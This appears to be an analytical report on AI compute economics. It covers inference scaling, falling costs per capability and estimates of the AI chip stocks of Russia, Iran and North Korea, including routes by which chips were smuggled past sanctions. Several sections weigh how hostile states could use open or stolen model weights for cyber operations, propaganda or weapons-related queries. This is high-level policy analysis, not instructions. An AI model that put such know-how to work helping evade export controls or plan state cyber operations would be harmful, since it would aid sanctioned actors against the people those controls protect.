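These prices are out of date, but returns of this shape reduce the disadvantage of having few chips. If a tenfold increase in compute adds only a fixed number of points, a tenfold decrease removes only the same number. A state with a tenth of its rival's compute can complete as many tasks with somewhat worse results, or match its rival's compute per task and complete a tenth as many.

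### Longer answers or better training

A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and generates more text. Only the extra text increases the compute used per task, so it matters whether the performance gains come from the training or the text. To separate the two effects, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from.

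Ord took Epoch AI's scores for Sonnet 3.7 at different reasoning lengths, drew a line through them, and extended it back to the number of tokens the older model had used. This let him estimate how well Sonnet 3.7 would do if it wrote no more than the older model. He credited any advantage at that length to better training and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

| Test | Points from better training | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
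|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad-style mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

An earlier analysis by two Epoch AI researchers credited training and reasoning about equally for the improvement. They measured the effect of training by switching off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning, but its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for this difference in length.

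On MATH, a 28-point gain from a 30-fold increase in reasoning length is about 19 points per tenfold increase. An operator who had to cut the reasoning to a tenth of its length would lose roughly 19 points but would still have a useful model.

The evidence covers only one pair of models from one company, and both are now old. A straight line also cannot fit scores near 0% or 100%, which affects the AIME result most, though Ord found that using a curve did not change the main conclusion. The split is also a little artificial, because the model learned to use long chains of reasoning through training. Sonnet 3.5 would probably have gained much less from 30 times as many tokens.

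Ord's later preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated that developers need about 10,000 times as much of this kind of training to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. He concluded that most further gains from reasoning models would have to come from longer answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on training and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Both objections seem fair, and falling costs limit how long any particular task stays out of reach.

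Anyone who downloads a model gets the benefit of its training for free but must supply the computing power to run it, and longer answers need more. For this reason, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects rapid growth in inference to make open weights somewhat less important. If part of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 comes from writing more, a state that switched to it without buying chips will complete fewer tasks a day.

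### How 2026 models differ

Early reasoning models stopped improving when their chains of thought ran much longer than those in training. If the longest chains in training were 100,000 tokens, for example, a model did no better with a million. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks there is good evidence that o1 and DeepSeek's R1 worked this way. Some newer models keep improving well past the lengths used in training. Tillman believes developers began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to be easier in fields where a model can check its progress, such as mathematics and cyber.

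The old limit on useful compute helped operators with few chips, because a richer rival with the same model soon reached a point where more compute didn't improve its results. Where that limit is gone, the rival can keep improving its results by adding compute. Davenport (2026) recounts in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that OpenAI, for instance, set about 10,000 agents to work on a single problem in 2026. A mid-tier state could download a capable model and still be unable to use it on that scale.

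But spending more on each task does not guarantee a better result. Clark reports scores from SciUniverse, a test in which models run a partly automated laboratory. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.3% of the tasks at $40.61 each, while an OpenAI model passed 32.5% at $52.37 each. Better training evidently still makes a large difference. These costs also partly reflect the size of the tasks, since a job that takes a person a day needs more tokens than a puzzle that takes a minute, even for a very efficient model.

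Extra compute also helps more with some skills than others. Ord notes in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree inference-time scaling, is limited to skills whose results a developer can check and cares enough about to train for. Finding a flaw in a program fits that description much better than changing a voter's mind, so a shortage of compute per task probably hampers a state's cyber operations more than its propaganda.

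## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

If a model needs a lot of compute for every task, its weights are worth less to a state with few chips. Ord argues that open release and theft of weights therefore matter less than they used to. The argument assumes that the compute stays expensive, but the price of reaching any given level of performance has fallen very fast.

### Ord's argument about weights

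In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), Ord considers a scenario in which larger training runs stop paying off and new abilities come mainly from using more compute on each task. For example, training might stay at about the level of GPT-4 while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold. A thief who steals the weights avoids the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, a saving Ord expected to shrink about fourfold each year as training became more efficient. The thief still has to pay for all the inference, and using the model as widely as its developer does would cost much more than the theft saved on training.

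The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download, because their users also have to pay for longer answers themselves. Ord concludes that these models would become less valuable, less dangerous and less strategically important. If each task took a hundred times as much compute, the same chips could also do only 1% as many tasks.

Ord later softened the claim. In February 2025 he wrote that rapid growth in inference would "lower the importance" of open-weight models and of securing closed ones. In October, Ord wrote "somewhat lower" and added an exception for thieves who want excellent results on only a few tasks, such as learning how to get hold of chemical or biological weapons. Growth in inference may help these thieves, because they can make up for a weaker model by using more compute. The February essay offers a rule of thumb for this trade:

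**effective orders of magnitude ≈ orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference compute**

By this rule, using 100 times as much inference compute on a task helps about as much as using 25 times as much compute in training. Ord warned that many methods of the time stopped improving results beyond a certain point. Even so, the exception may matter more than the general argument for a mid-tier state with a short list of important targets.

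The argument also assumes that the extra inference happens after release. Ord separately considers the case where developers use it during training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. The program began with a model that judged moves without looking ahead. It called that model thousands of times to search several moves ahead, which made it a much stronger player, and played 25,000 games against itself at that strength. It then trained the model to predict the search's chosen moves without searching, and repeated the cycle. The developer pays for the search once, and the resulting skill is stored in the weights. A downloaded or stolen model therefore becomes more valuable as more developers use this method.

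### What the same score costs a year later

To see whether inference stays expensive, researchers can pick a test score and track the cheapest way to reach it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did this with the largest set of such prices they knew of. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and took the lowest price on offer for each model. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three tests. Multiplying tokens by prices gave the cost of running the whole test, so a model that wrote longer answers counted as more expensive even if each token was cheap. They then fitted an equation of this form:

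**log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time**

The equation uses a version of the score that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. c shows how fast the cost changes at a fixed score. The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. The table shows how many times cheaper the same score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

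| Test | All models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad-style mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a price fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Of the three tests, the software test is the closest to cyber work but has the weakest data, with 21 prices for 19 models. Its interval for the yearly factor includes 1, so the data do not rule out that the price of fixing software stayed the same.

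These estimates are much lower than Epoch AI's earlier estimate that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The earlier analysis compared prices per token, so it did not account for newer models using more tokens. It also covered the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This can happen even while the price of a fixed capability falls. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next record takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. The estimate for record-holders is rough because the trend on each test is based on only five to seven models.

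A buyer with a fixed budget therefore falls behind the best scores, by an amount that depends on the skill. On GPQA Diamond, the best scores rose 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost. The difference was only 12% on the software test and 14% on the mathematics test. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that those two skills gained more from reinforcement learning, which does not directly make a model more expensive to run. If cyber skills behave like software skills, as seems likely, a state with a fixed stock of chips would fall behind less than one would expect from the rising cost of the best scores.

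### Thirteen times a year

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate that covers a longer period. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill since 2023. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, so work that cost a dollar would cost about 8 cents a year later. The annual fall was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

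*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the work (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives the most striking case. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at a cost of about $0.30 a question. GPT-5.6 Luna, from mid-2026, did as well for $0.0004, about 725 times less. The summary dates o3 to January 2025, but OpenAI released only the smaller o3-mini that month and o3 itself in April. The drop therefore took 18 months counting from January, or about 15 counting from April.

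The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The rate is 75-fold a year at that point and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread when they grouped models by score: the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for an ability that no competitor sells yet. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from the task needing less computation.

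Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sees the trend as a reason to worry less about open models, because the leading developers' models are also becoming cheaper at every level of performance. This matters to a customer who can choose between suppliers, but a security service that wants to run the model itself gains only when the savings reach models whose weights it can get. The savings mostly seem to reach such models. Gundlach and colleagues found that, as of November 2025, open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and moderate cost on GPQA Diamond, and closed models led mainly at the very top.

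*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides the main evidence against a rapid fall, using 21,024 listed prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, the price of a token roughly halved each year, a much slower fall than other estimates show. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose as fast as token prices fell. The estimated yearly rate depends heavily on which tests are used to measure quality. When Zhu dropped tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the rate changed by two-thirds, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

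Much of the disagreement probably comes from which models each analysis counts. Zhu's index covers a broad market that includes many poor-value models, while Roodman's follows the cheapest model at each score. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, even those that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, the yearly fall in price on GPQA Diamond shrank from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold, which is too small to distinguish from no change. The large savings therefore go to users who keep switching to the most efficient model. A state that runs open weights can do this about as easily as anyone if its engineers keep up with new releases and test them.

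### Which savings reach old chips

A state that cannot buy new hardware benefits only from those changes in the market price that come from reducing the computation each task needs on the chips it already has.

Better small models help most. Developers keep finding ways to train a small model to match an earlier large one. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them gets the full saving in computation and memory.

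Distillation is one of the main ways to make such models. A small model trained to imitate a strong model's reasoning can learn what the strong model needed a lot of computation to work out. The six Chinese developers accused of distilling American models have in effect passed on some of this benefit to anyone who downloads their models. A mid-tier state could also distill models itself, for example by having GLM-5.3 write examples of one narrow job, such as sorting intercepted messages, and training a small model on them. This would take far less compute than building a model from scratch, but it would need skilled engineers, and the small model would probably be poor at anything else.

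Models can also learn to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. According to Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Shorter reasoning is a property of the weights, so it works on old chips as well as new ones. But if the model that needs fewer tokens is also larger, an operator with little chip memory may not be able to run it.

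Most improvements in serving software also work on old chips, but engineers usually tune them for the newest hardware first, so a state with older chips may have to wait or do some of the tuning itself. Some efficiency methods, such as having the model attend to only part of a long text, are built into the model's design, so a state gets them along with the weights.

A state that cannot buy better chips does not benefit from them. It also does not benefit from competition between sellers, which lowers their profits but not the amount of computation their chips do.

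Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They attributed the gap between the closed and open price trends to competition, because anyone can host an open-weight model and sellers therefore cannot add much profit to its price. They then removed the fall in hardware costs, about 30% a year, and attributed the rest to algorithms, which here include better training, distillation and serving software. On the mathematics test, the price fell by a factor of 11.7 a year, made up of factors of about 2.5 from competition, 1.4 from hardware and 3.3 from algorithms. On GPQA Diamond, the factors are about 1.2, 1.4 and 3.2.

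In the formula for tasks per day, the best single estimate is therefore that a state's fixed stock of chips could do about **three times as much work** of the same difficulty each year as the year before. The figure is uncertain, with intervals from about 1.4 to 8. It is what remains after the team subtracted everything it could estimate, so it includes any other reason for lower prices, such as hosts learning to keep their chips busier.

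### Ord and Denain on whether the cost lasts

Ord and Denain have debated how much this fall in price matters. Ord sees longer answers as a problem because a company cannot spread their cost over more customers, as it can the cost of training.

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examined whether the best agents were becoming more expensive, using a chart from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities by how long the same tasks take people. Ord divided each agent's cost by the human working time it could replace, on tasks that the agent completed half the time. At their most economical, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour, for xAI's Grok 4, and $40 an hour, for o3, compared with $120 for a human programmer. The cost rose steeply near the limit of an agent's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on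 two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half.

Ord called this moderate evidence that even the hourly cost was rising, but it seems weaker than that. The trend depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5, and METR had only estimated their prices from those of an older and expensive model. The method also divides the most an agent was allowed to use on any task by the length of a typical task. Most successful attempts probably cost much less than the maximum, so the hourly figures are likely to be too high.

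Denain replied in February 2026, after Ord had commented on the text. He agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, that training a model does not remove those steps, and that the cost can be significant at first. But he objects that every model in Ord's comparison of agents was among the best when it came out, so the comparison doesn't show how much cheaper the same work becomes later. Denain estimates that the price falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. If a job cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the price down to $500 after two years.

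Denain also has doubts about his own side of the argument. A model below a certain size probably cannot be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models seem to fail more easily on unfamiliar work and tend to do better on tests than in practice, so the price of reaching a given test score may fall faster than the price of real work.

The two positions are closer than they look. In the same essay on agents, Ord allows that users would have to wait for new abilities to come down in price. In a forum discussion with Tremlett that month, he expected scores to keep rising partly because developers were spending more on inference, and he worried about the cost of achieving them. Ord's point holds for a state that wants the newest abilities as soon as they appear, and Denain's for one that can wait. How much a state loses by waiting depends on the use. A fluent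 forged letter is as useful in 2027 as in 2026, but a model that can find last year's software flaws is less useful once defenders have used a better one to find and fix them.

### A task that costs $10,000 today

Suppose a state wants an agent to do a difficult job that costs $10,000 in inference today. The table shows what the same job would cost later at each measured rate of price decline.

| Measure | Yearly fall | After one year | After two years |
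|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, price per completed task | None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3 times | $3,300 | $1,100 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5 times | $2,000 | $400 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10 times | $1,000 | $100 |
| Roodman, average | 13 times | $770 | $59 |
| Roodman and Bye, ability reached for the first time today | 75 times, slowing to 4.7 | $270 | $29 |

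The last row assumes that the fall slows evenly over the two years. The choice of measure can change the second-year figure by a factor of more than 300. The row for algorithms is the most relevant to a state that runs open-weight models on its own old chips, with dollars read as chip time. At that rate, a job that takes up a server for 30 days now would take ten days next year and a little over three the year after.

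The same arithmetic gives the delay that a shortage of chips imposes:

**years of waiting = log(compute needed now ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly fall)**

If the compute needed for a job falls threefold each year, a state with a tenth of the initial requirement would have to wait about two years before it could do the job. The wait would be 17 months if the requirement falls fivefold each year, and one year if it falls tenfold. With a hundredth of the compute, each wait doubles. The wait starts when an open-weight model can first do the job, which has recently been about half a year after the best closed model could. A shortage of compute therefore causes a delay, and becomes a lasting barrier only if the state always needs the latest capability or the requirement stops falling.

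### From test prices to real operations

None of the price studies measured a hacking operation or a propaganda campaign. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam, and Roodman's tests include chess and puzzles. Test questions have known answers and take a few minutes, whereas an operation against a live network can last weeks, and a mistake may alert the target. If a cheaper model makes slightly more mistakes, the attacker may lose more than it saves. The cost of real operations is therefore likely to fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

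List prices are also a poor guide to what inference costs an operator with its own servers. They include the seller's profit, or are set below cost if the seller is using investors' money to win customers. They also reflect the newest chips and the large batches that a busy provider can run. For a security service that has already bought its servers, running a job mainly means paying for electricity and making other jobs wait. Such a service benefits from a new open-weight model that needs half the tokens, even if list prices stay the same, but not from an OpenAI price cut.

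### A possible compute crunch

Falling prices also depend on an adequate supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenRouter's traffic grew 37% in October, well above the roughly 14% a month implied by Li's estimate of agent capacity. This also suggests that demand is outpacing supply, though one month on one marketplace is weak evidence about the world. If demand for tokens keeps growing faster than supply, sellers will have to raise prices or ration access, even while each task needs less computation.

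The prices that companies paid up to September showed little sign of this. Fortune (2026) cites figures from Ramp, which handles business spending, showing American firms paying 68 cents per million tokens, down from a peak of $1.15 in March. Part of the drop came from customers moving to cheaper models. The leading models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. The average price can therefore fall while the best models stay scarce.

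A compute crunch would hurt mid-tier states that hoped to rent capacity or buy chips through middlemen, because they would be bidding against American companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter. Chips that a state already owns would run as fast as before, and better open-weight models would keep making them more productive.

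## What chips Russia, Iran and North Korea have

There is enough public evidence to roughly estimate Russia's stock of AI chips. There is much less evidence on Iran and North Korea, so any number for them is closer to a guess.

### How the world's chips are divided

In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a database that traces where AI chips end up. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18% or so is divided among all other countries, most of which can buy chips legally. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar split when it added up the performance of known AI supercomputers, with 75% in the United States and 15% in China.

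The world's AI computing capacity passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both base H100-equivalents on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. A country with 15,000 H100-equivalents had a thousandth of the world's total in January. If the total has kept growing about 2.6-fold a year, it should now be well over 30 million, and that country's share would have fallen by more than half unless it has bought more chips.

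National shares show where chips are, not who uses them. *AI supply chain country report*, by Cambridge researchers Liu and Turobov (2026), distinguishes activity on a country's territory from activity by companies based there, and warns that neither proves government control. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

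### What customs records miss

Epoch AI's database combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, since chips that a country makes for its own use never cross a border. Customs agencies in the exporting and importing countries each record the value and product code of a normal shipment, but the codes are broad. Code 854231, which analysts often use as a proxy for AI hardware, covers processors of all kinds. World imports under that code came to $304 billion in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, and analysts have to estimate how much of that was AI accelerators.

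Comparing the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade can expose smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The comparison works only if at least one country records the goods correctly. In October 2026, Malaysian customs stopped a shipment of AI servers that the sender had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If the buyer had declared them the same way on arrival, neither country's records would have shown that the shipment contained AI hardware.

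The method is weakest for Russia. KSE (2026), a Ukrainian tracker of Russian imports of goods with military uses, has no data from the United Arab Emirates and only partial data from Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Thailand. The countries it covers have long supplied 97% to 98% of Russia's total imports, so the gap is small for ordinary trade. The gap could still be large for smuggled chips, which are more likely to pass through the countries with missing data.

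Russia's own records are also unreliable. Its customs service counted 37,000 Intel and AMD processors in 2024, down from 537,000 a year earlier, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, as reported by TechSpot. But Rikor, a Russian computer assembler, says it bought more than 120,000 that year, over three times the official count for the whole country. These figures cover ordinary processors, but there is little reason to expect more accurate records for AI accelerators, which are more sensitive.

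China's case suggests how large the error can be. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's computing capacity. Chinese companies could also make chips domestically and, for much of that time, legally buy some Nvidia chips. Russia has had neither option since 2022, so smuggled chips could make up most of its current stock.

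### Russia's known clusters

Russia trains AI models on supercomputers that it built before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and that run on older Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November. The report says Russia is struggling to catch up in AI because sanctions have cut off its supply of new chips.

The best-documented machines belong to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and Sber, its largest bank, which is majority state-owned. They had appeared on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers by 2021. The table converts their chips into H100-equivalents. The A100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the H100, and the V100 came before that.

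| Machine | Owner | Main chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov | Yandex | About 3,700 A100s | About 1,170 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | About 800 A100s | About 250 |
| Christofari | Sber | 1,200 V100s | About 75 |
| MSU-270 | Moscow State University | Not public | About 400 |

MSU-270 is an exception to the pre-war pattern, since the university opened it in 2023. The university put its speed at 400 petaflops (400 million billion operations per second) for AI work. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is a guess, the machine equals about 400 H100s. The machines in the table total roughly 1,900 H100-equivalents.

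An official Russian figure suggests that few other large machines existed before the war. The national AI strategy, as revised in 2024, puts the country's supercomputing capacity in 2022 at 0.073 exaflops, which is almost exactly the combined total of the seven Russian machines then on the TOP500 list. The government may simply have copied the list, in which case the figure would leave out secret machines and ordinary data centres. The strategy sets a target of at least one exaflop by 2030. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer reached 0.56 exaflops on the TOP500 test with 14,400 H100s, so Russia could meet its target with about 26,000. American companies now put many times that number into a single data centre.

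Measuring old chips in H100-equivalents understates how useful they are for inference. An A100 counts as less than a third of an H100, but the 80-gigabyte version has as much memory and reads it about 60% as fast. A server with eight of them could hold the 4-bit version of GLM-5.3, a leading open-weight model, just as an H100 server can. Some of Yandex's A100s have only 40 gigabytes, so one copy would need two of those servers. Even so, Yandex's three supercomputers could hold several hundred copies, so Russia has the hardware to run the model.

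But Russian intelligence services cannot count on having these chips to themselves. Yandex needs its machines for search and other services, and Sber needs its own for GigaChat, its family of AI models. The government could probably requisition capacity in an emergency, though this would do both companies some harm. Some machines may also be out of service. AsiaOne reports that Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres and supercomputers earlier in 2026. Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how much damage the drones did. Putin later signed a decree that lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree.

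Kazakhstan shows how quickly a country not under sanctions could overtake Russia. Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, said in October that it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At eight chips per server, that is up to 2,400 B300s, or about 5,500 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the total for the Russian machines in the table. The group's founder, Timur Turlov, gave up Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut business ties with Russia, so the order should not count towards Russia's stock. But Russian companies operate freely in Kazakhstan, and Yandex is the country's biggest employer, according to President Tokayev.

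### The $108 million of Nvidia products

Sanctions stopped Nvidia's direct sales to Russia, but its products still reached the country. On 5 December 2026 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle published an investigation of customs records from February 2022 onwards. *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Russian companies bought more than $108 million of Nvidia products through over 300 intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland. EU or US sanctions already covered most of the products when the intermediaries shipped them.

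The $108 million figure is approximate. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* gives the same finding in euros, so the dollar figure was probably converted from a round number. *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* (Morales, 2026) reports that most of the intermediaries exported Nvidia products to Russia only once. On average, each sold about $360,000 worth, less than the price of one large AI server.

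Dividing the total by the price of a chip gives the largest number of data-centre chips it could have bought. Two cases from Asia suggest a price of about $50,000. A trader shipped more than 2,000 advanced chips to mainland China for $103 million, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) values the servers seized in October at about $400,000 each, which is $50,000 per chip if each server held eight, though officials have not named the chips. In legal trade, an H100 costs closer to $30,000.

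**maximum number of chips = total spending ÷ price per chip**

$108 million would buy 3,600 H100s at $30,000 each, enough for 450 servers, or about 2,160 at $50,000 each, enough for 270. Buying older chips would not raise the bound much in H100-equivalents, because an A100 is cheaper but also counts as less than one H100.

The real number is almost certainly lower, because Nvidia sells much more than data-centre chips. It also sells gaming cards, network equipment and the Jetson, a small computer for robots and drones that costs hundreds of dollars rather than tens of thousands. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* says Jetson modules help Russia's Lancet drones identify and track targets. Ukrainian military intelligence found another Jetson in the wreckage of a new Russian cruise missile, and its markings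 dated its packaging to October 2025, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. The Jetson in that missile has at most 16 gigabytes of memory. Holding GLM-5.3 at 4 bits would take at least two dozen of them, and the links between them would be far too slow for practical use.

Faisal writes that much of the hardware was meant for drones, missiles, satellites and military AI systems. Fortune (2026) similarly reports that smugglers take advanced GPUs to China, while the chips that go to Russia are everyday microcontrollers, many of which end up in missiles. If only a third of the $108 million was spent on data-centre chips, Russia would have got between 700 and 1,200 of them.

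This bound applies only to the shipments that Yle found. According to Wccftech, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that equipment with H100s, worth up to $300 million in total, was reaching Russia through India. That is nearly three times Yle's total for all Nvidia products since 2022. The two findings can both be right, because customs forms for a complete server may name only the company that assembled it. A search for Nvidia products would then miss the most valuable shipments. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that traces illicit trade, had a similar problem in its study of diverted chips. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and says its totals are almost certainly too low.

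If the Indian route did carry $300 million of servers, it could have supplied 6,000 chips at $50,000 each or 10,000 at $30,000. Either number is several times the total in Russia's known clusters, so this one report affects the estimate more than everything Yle found. The report is also hard to reconcile with Reuters' description of Russia as still dependent on pre-war machines. Perhaps some of the equipment had no advanced chips or went on to other countries. The buyers may also have kept their purchases secret because they were evading sanctions.

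### Iran

Iran has been under US sanctions for much longer than Russia, so it could not buy chips freely just before the AI boom. Its best-known public machine is Simorgh, which Amirkabir University in Tehran unveiled in 2021 with a stated speed of 0.56 petaflops. About 14 H100s could match that at the speed per chip that Microsoft's Eagle achieved. Simorgh indicates only what Iran was able to show in public at the time.

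Iranian universities and companies certainly own other graphics cards and servers, but Simorgh is little help in estimating how many. The broad surveys don't help either. Liu and Turobov profile 47 countries and territories, including Russia and Kazakhstan, but not Iran or North Korea.

An upper estimate for Iran has to be based on what it could plausibly have bought. Iran earns billions of dollars a year from oil and trades heavily with the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries through which Nvidia products reached Russia. If Iran had spent as much on smuggled data-centre chips as Yle found Russia spending on all Nvidia products, it would have about 2,000 of them at $50,000 each. No direct evidence supports that assumption. The 2026 war in Iran may also have destroyed equipment or interrupted deliveries.

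### North Korea

North Korean scientists publish some AI research, and their papers occasionally name the hardware they used. In 2025 the Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean state think tank, reported that North Korean researchers had used a consumer graphics card from Nvidia. A consumer card can run a small model or train an image classifier, but GLM-5.3 would need at least 16 of the better ones, which have 24 gigabytes of memory each. The papers are also better evidence of what universities have than of what hacking units have, because hacking units don't publish papers about their equipment.

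Outside monitoring has become harder too. The UN panel of experts that investigated North Korea's sanctions evasion stopped work in April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal. A group of Western and Asian governments has since taken over some of the work, but it lacks the panel's official standing.

North Korea has enough money to buy chips. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and 500 chips at $50,000 each would cost less than 2% of that. Getting the servers into the country and keeping them running without the maker's help would be harder, but one or two would fit in an ordinary truck. North Korea may therefore have some chips already.

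### Electricity and domestic chip-making

At Sber's AI conference in November, Putin said shortages of electricity, power grids and complex components were bottlenecks in the technological race, and called for massive new investment. These shortages affect what Russia wants to build much more than the chips it already has.

The world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January needed just over 10 gigawatts, or about 700 watts each. At that rate, 20,000 would need 14 megawatts, or less than 30 with older chips, which use nearly twice as much power for the same work. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts. A Russian data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips would need new power lines and probably a new power station, but Russia has no way to get that many chips.

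The same is true of Iran and North Korea, although both have frequent power cuts. Two thousand H100-equivalents would need between 1.4 and 2.6 megawatts, and 500 would need less than 0.7 megawatts, which diesel generators could supply. Power cuts can raise costs by damaging equipment and interrupting long jobs, but a government that treats a few servers as a military priority can keep them powered.

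Chip-making is a much firmer limit, because none of the three states can make anything close to an H100. Mikron, Russia's largest chipmaker, works mainly with 90-nanometre and older processes, while Nvidia has the H100 made in Taiwan on a process several generations more advanced. Russian companies had designed better processors, such as Baikal and Elbrus, but they also relied on Taiwanese factories, which stopped supplying them in 2022. An accelerator also needs fast stacked memory, nearly all of which comes from two South Korean companies and one American one.

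China's experience suggests this will not change soon. Although Huawei has had years of state support and access to a far larger chip industry than Russia's, Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's limited output also leaves little for export. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May to discuss access to advanced Chinese chips, but a person who knew about the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive.

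### Estimates

Russia's low estimate of 2,000 H100-equivalents assumes that the known clusters still work and that smugglers have added almost nothing. The high estimate adds 3,600 for the $108 million that Yle reported and 10,000 for the Indian shipments, assuming that buyers spent all the money on H100s at the low price of $30,000 each. The total is about 15,600, which is rounded up to 20,000 to allow for unreported shipments. Each of these assumptions favors a high count, but the true number could still be higher. Somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 seems most likely, because the Indian route probably supplied some chips but fewer than its full value could buy.

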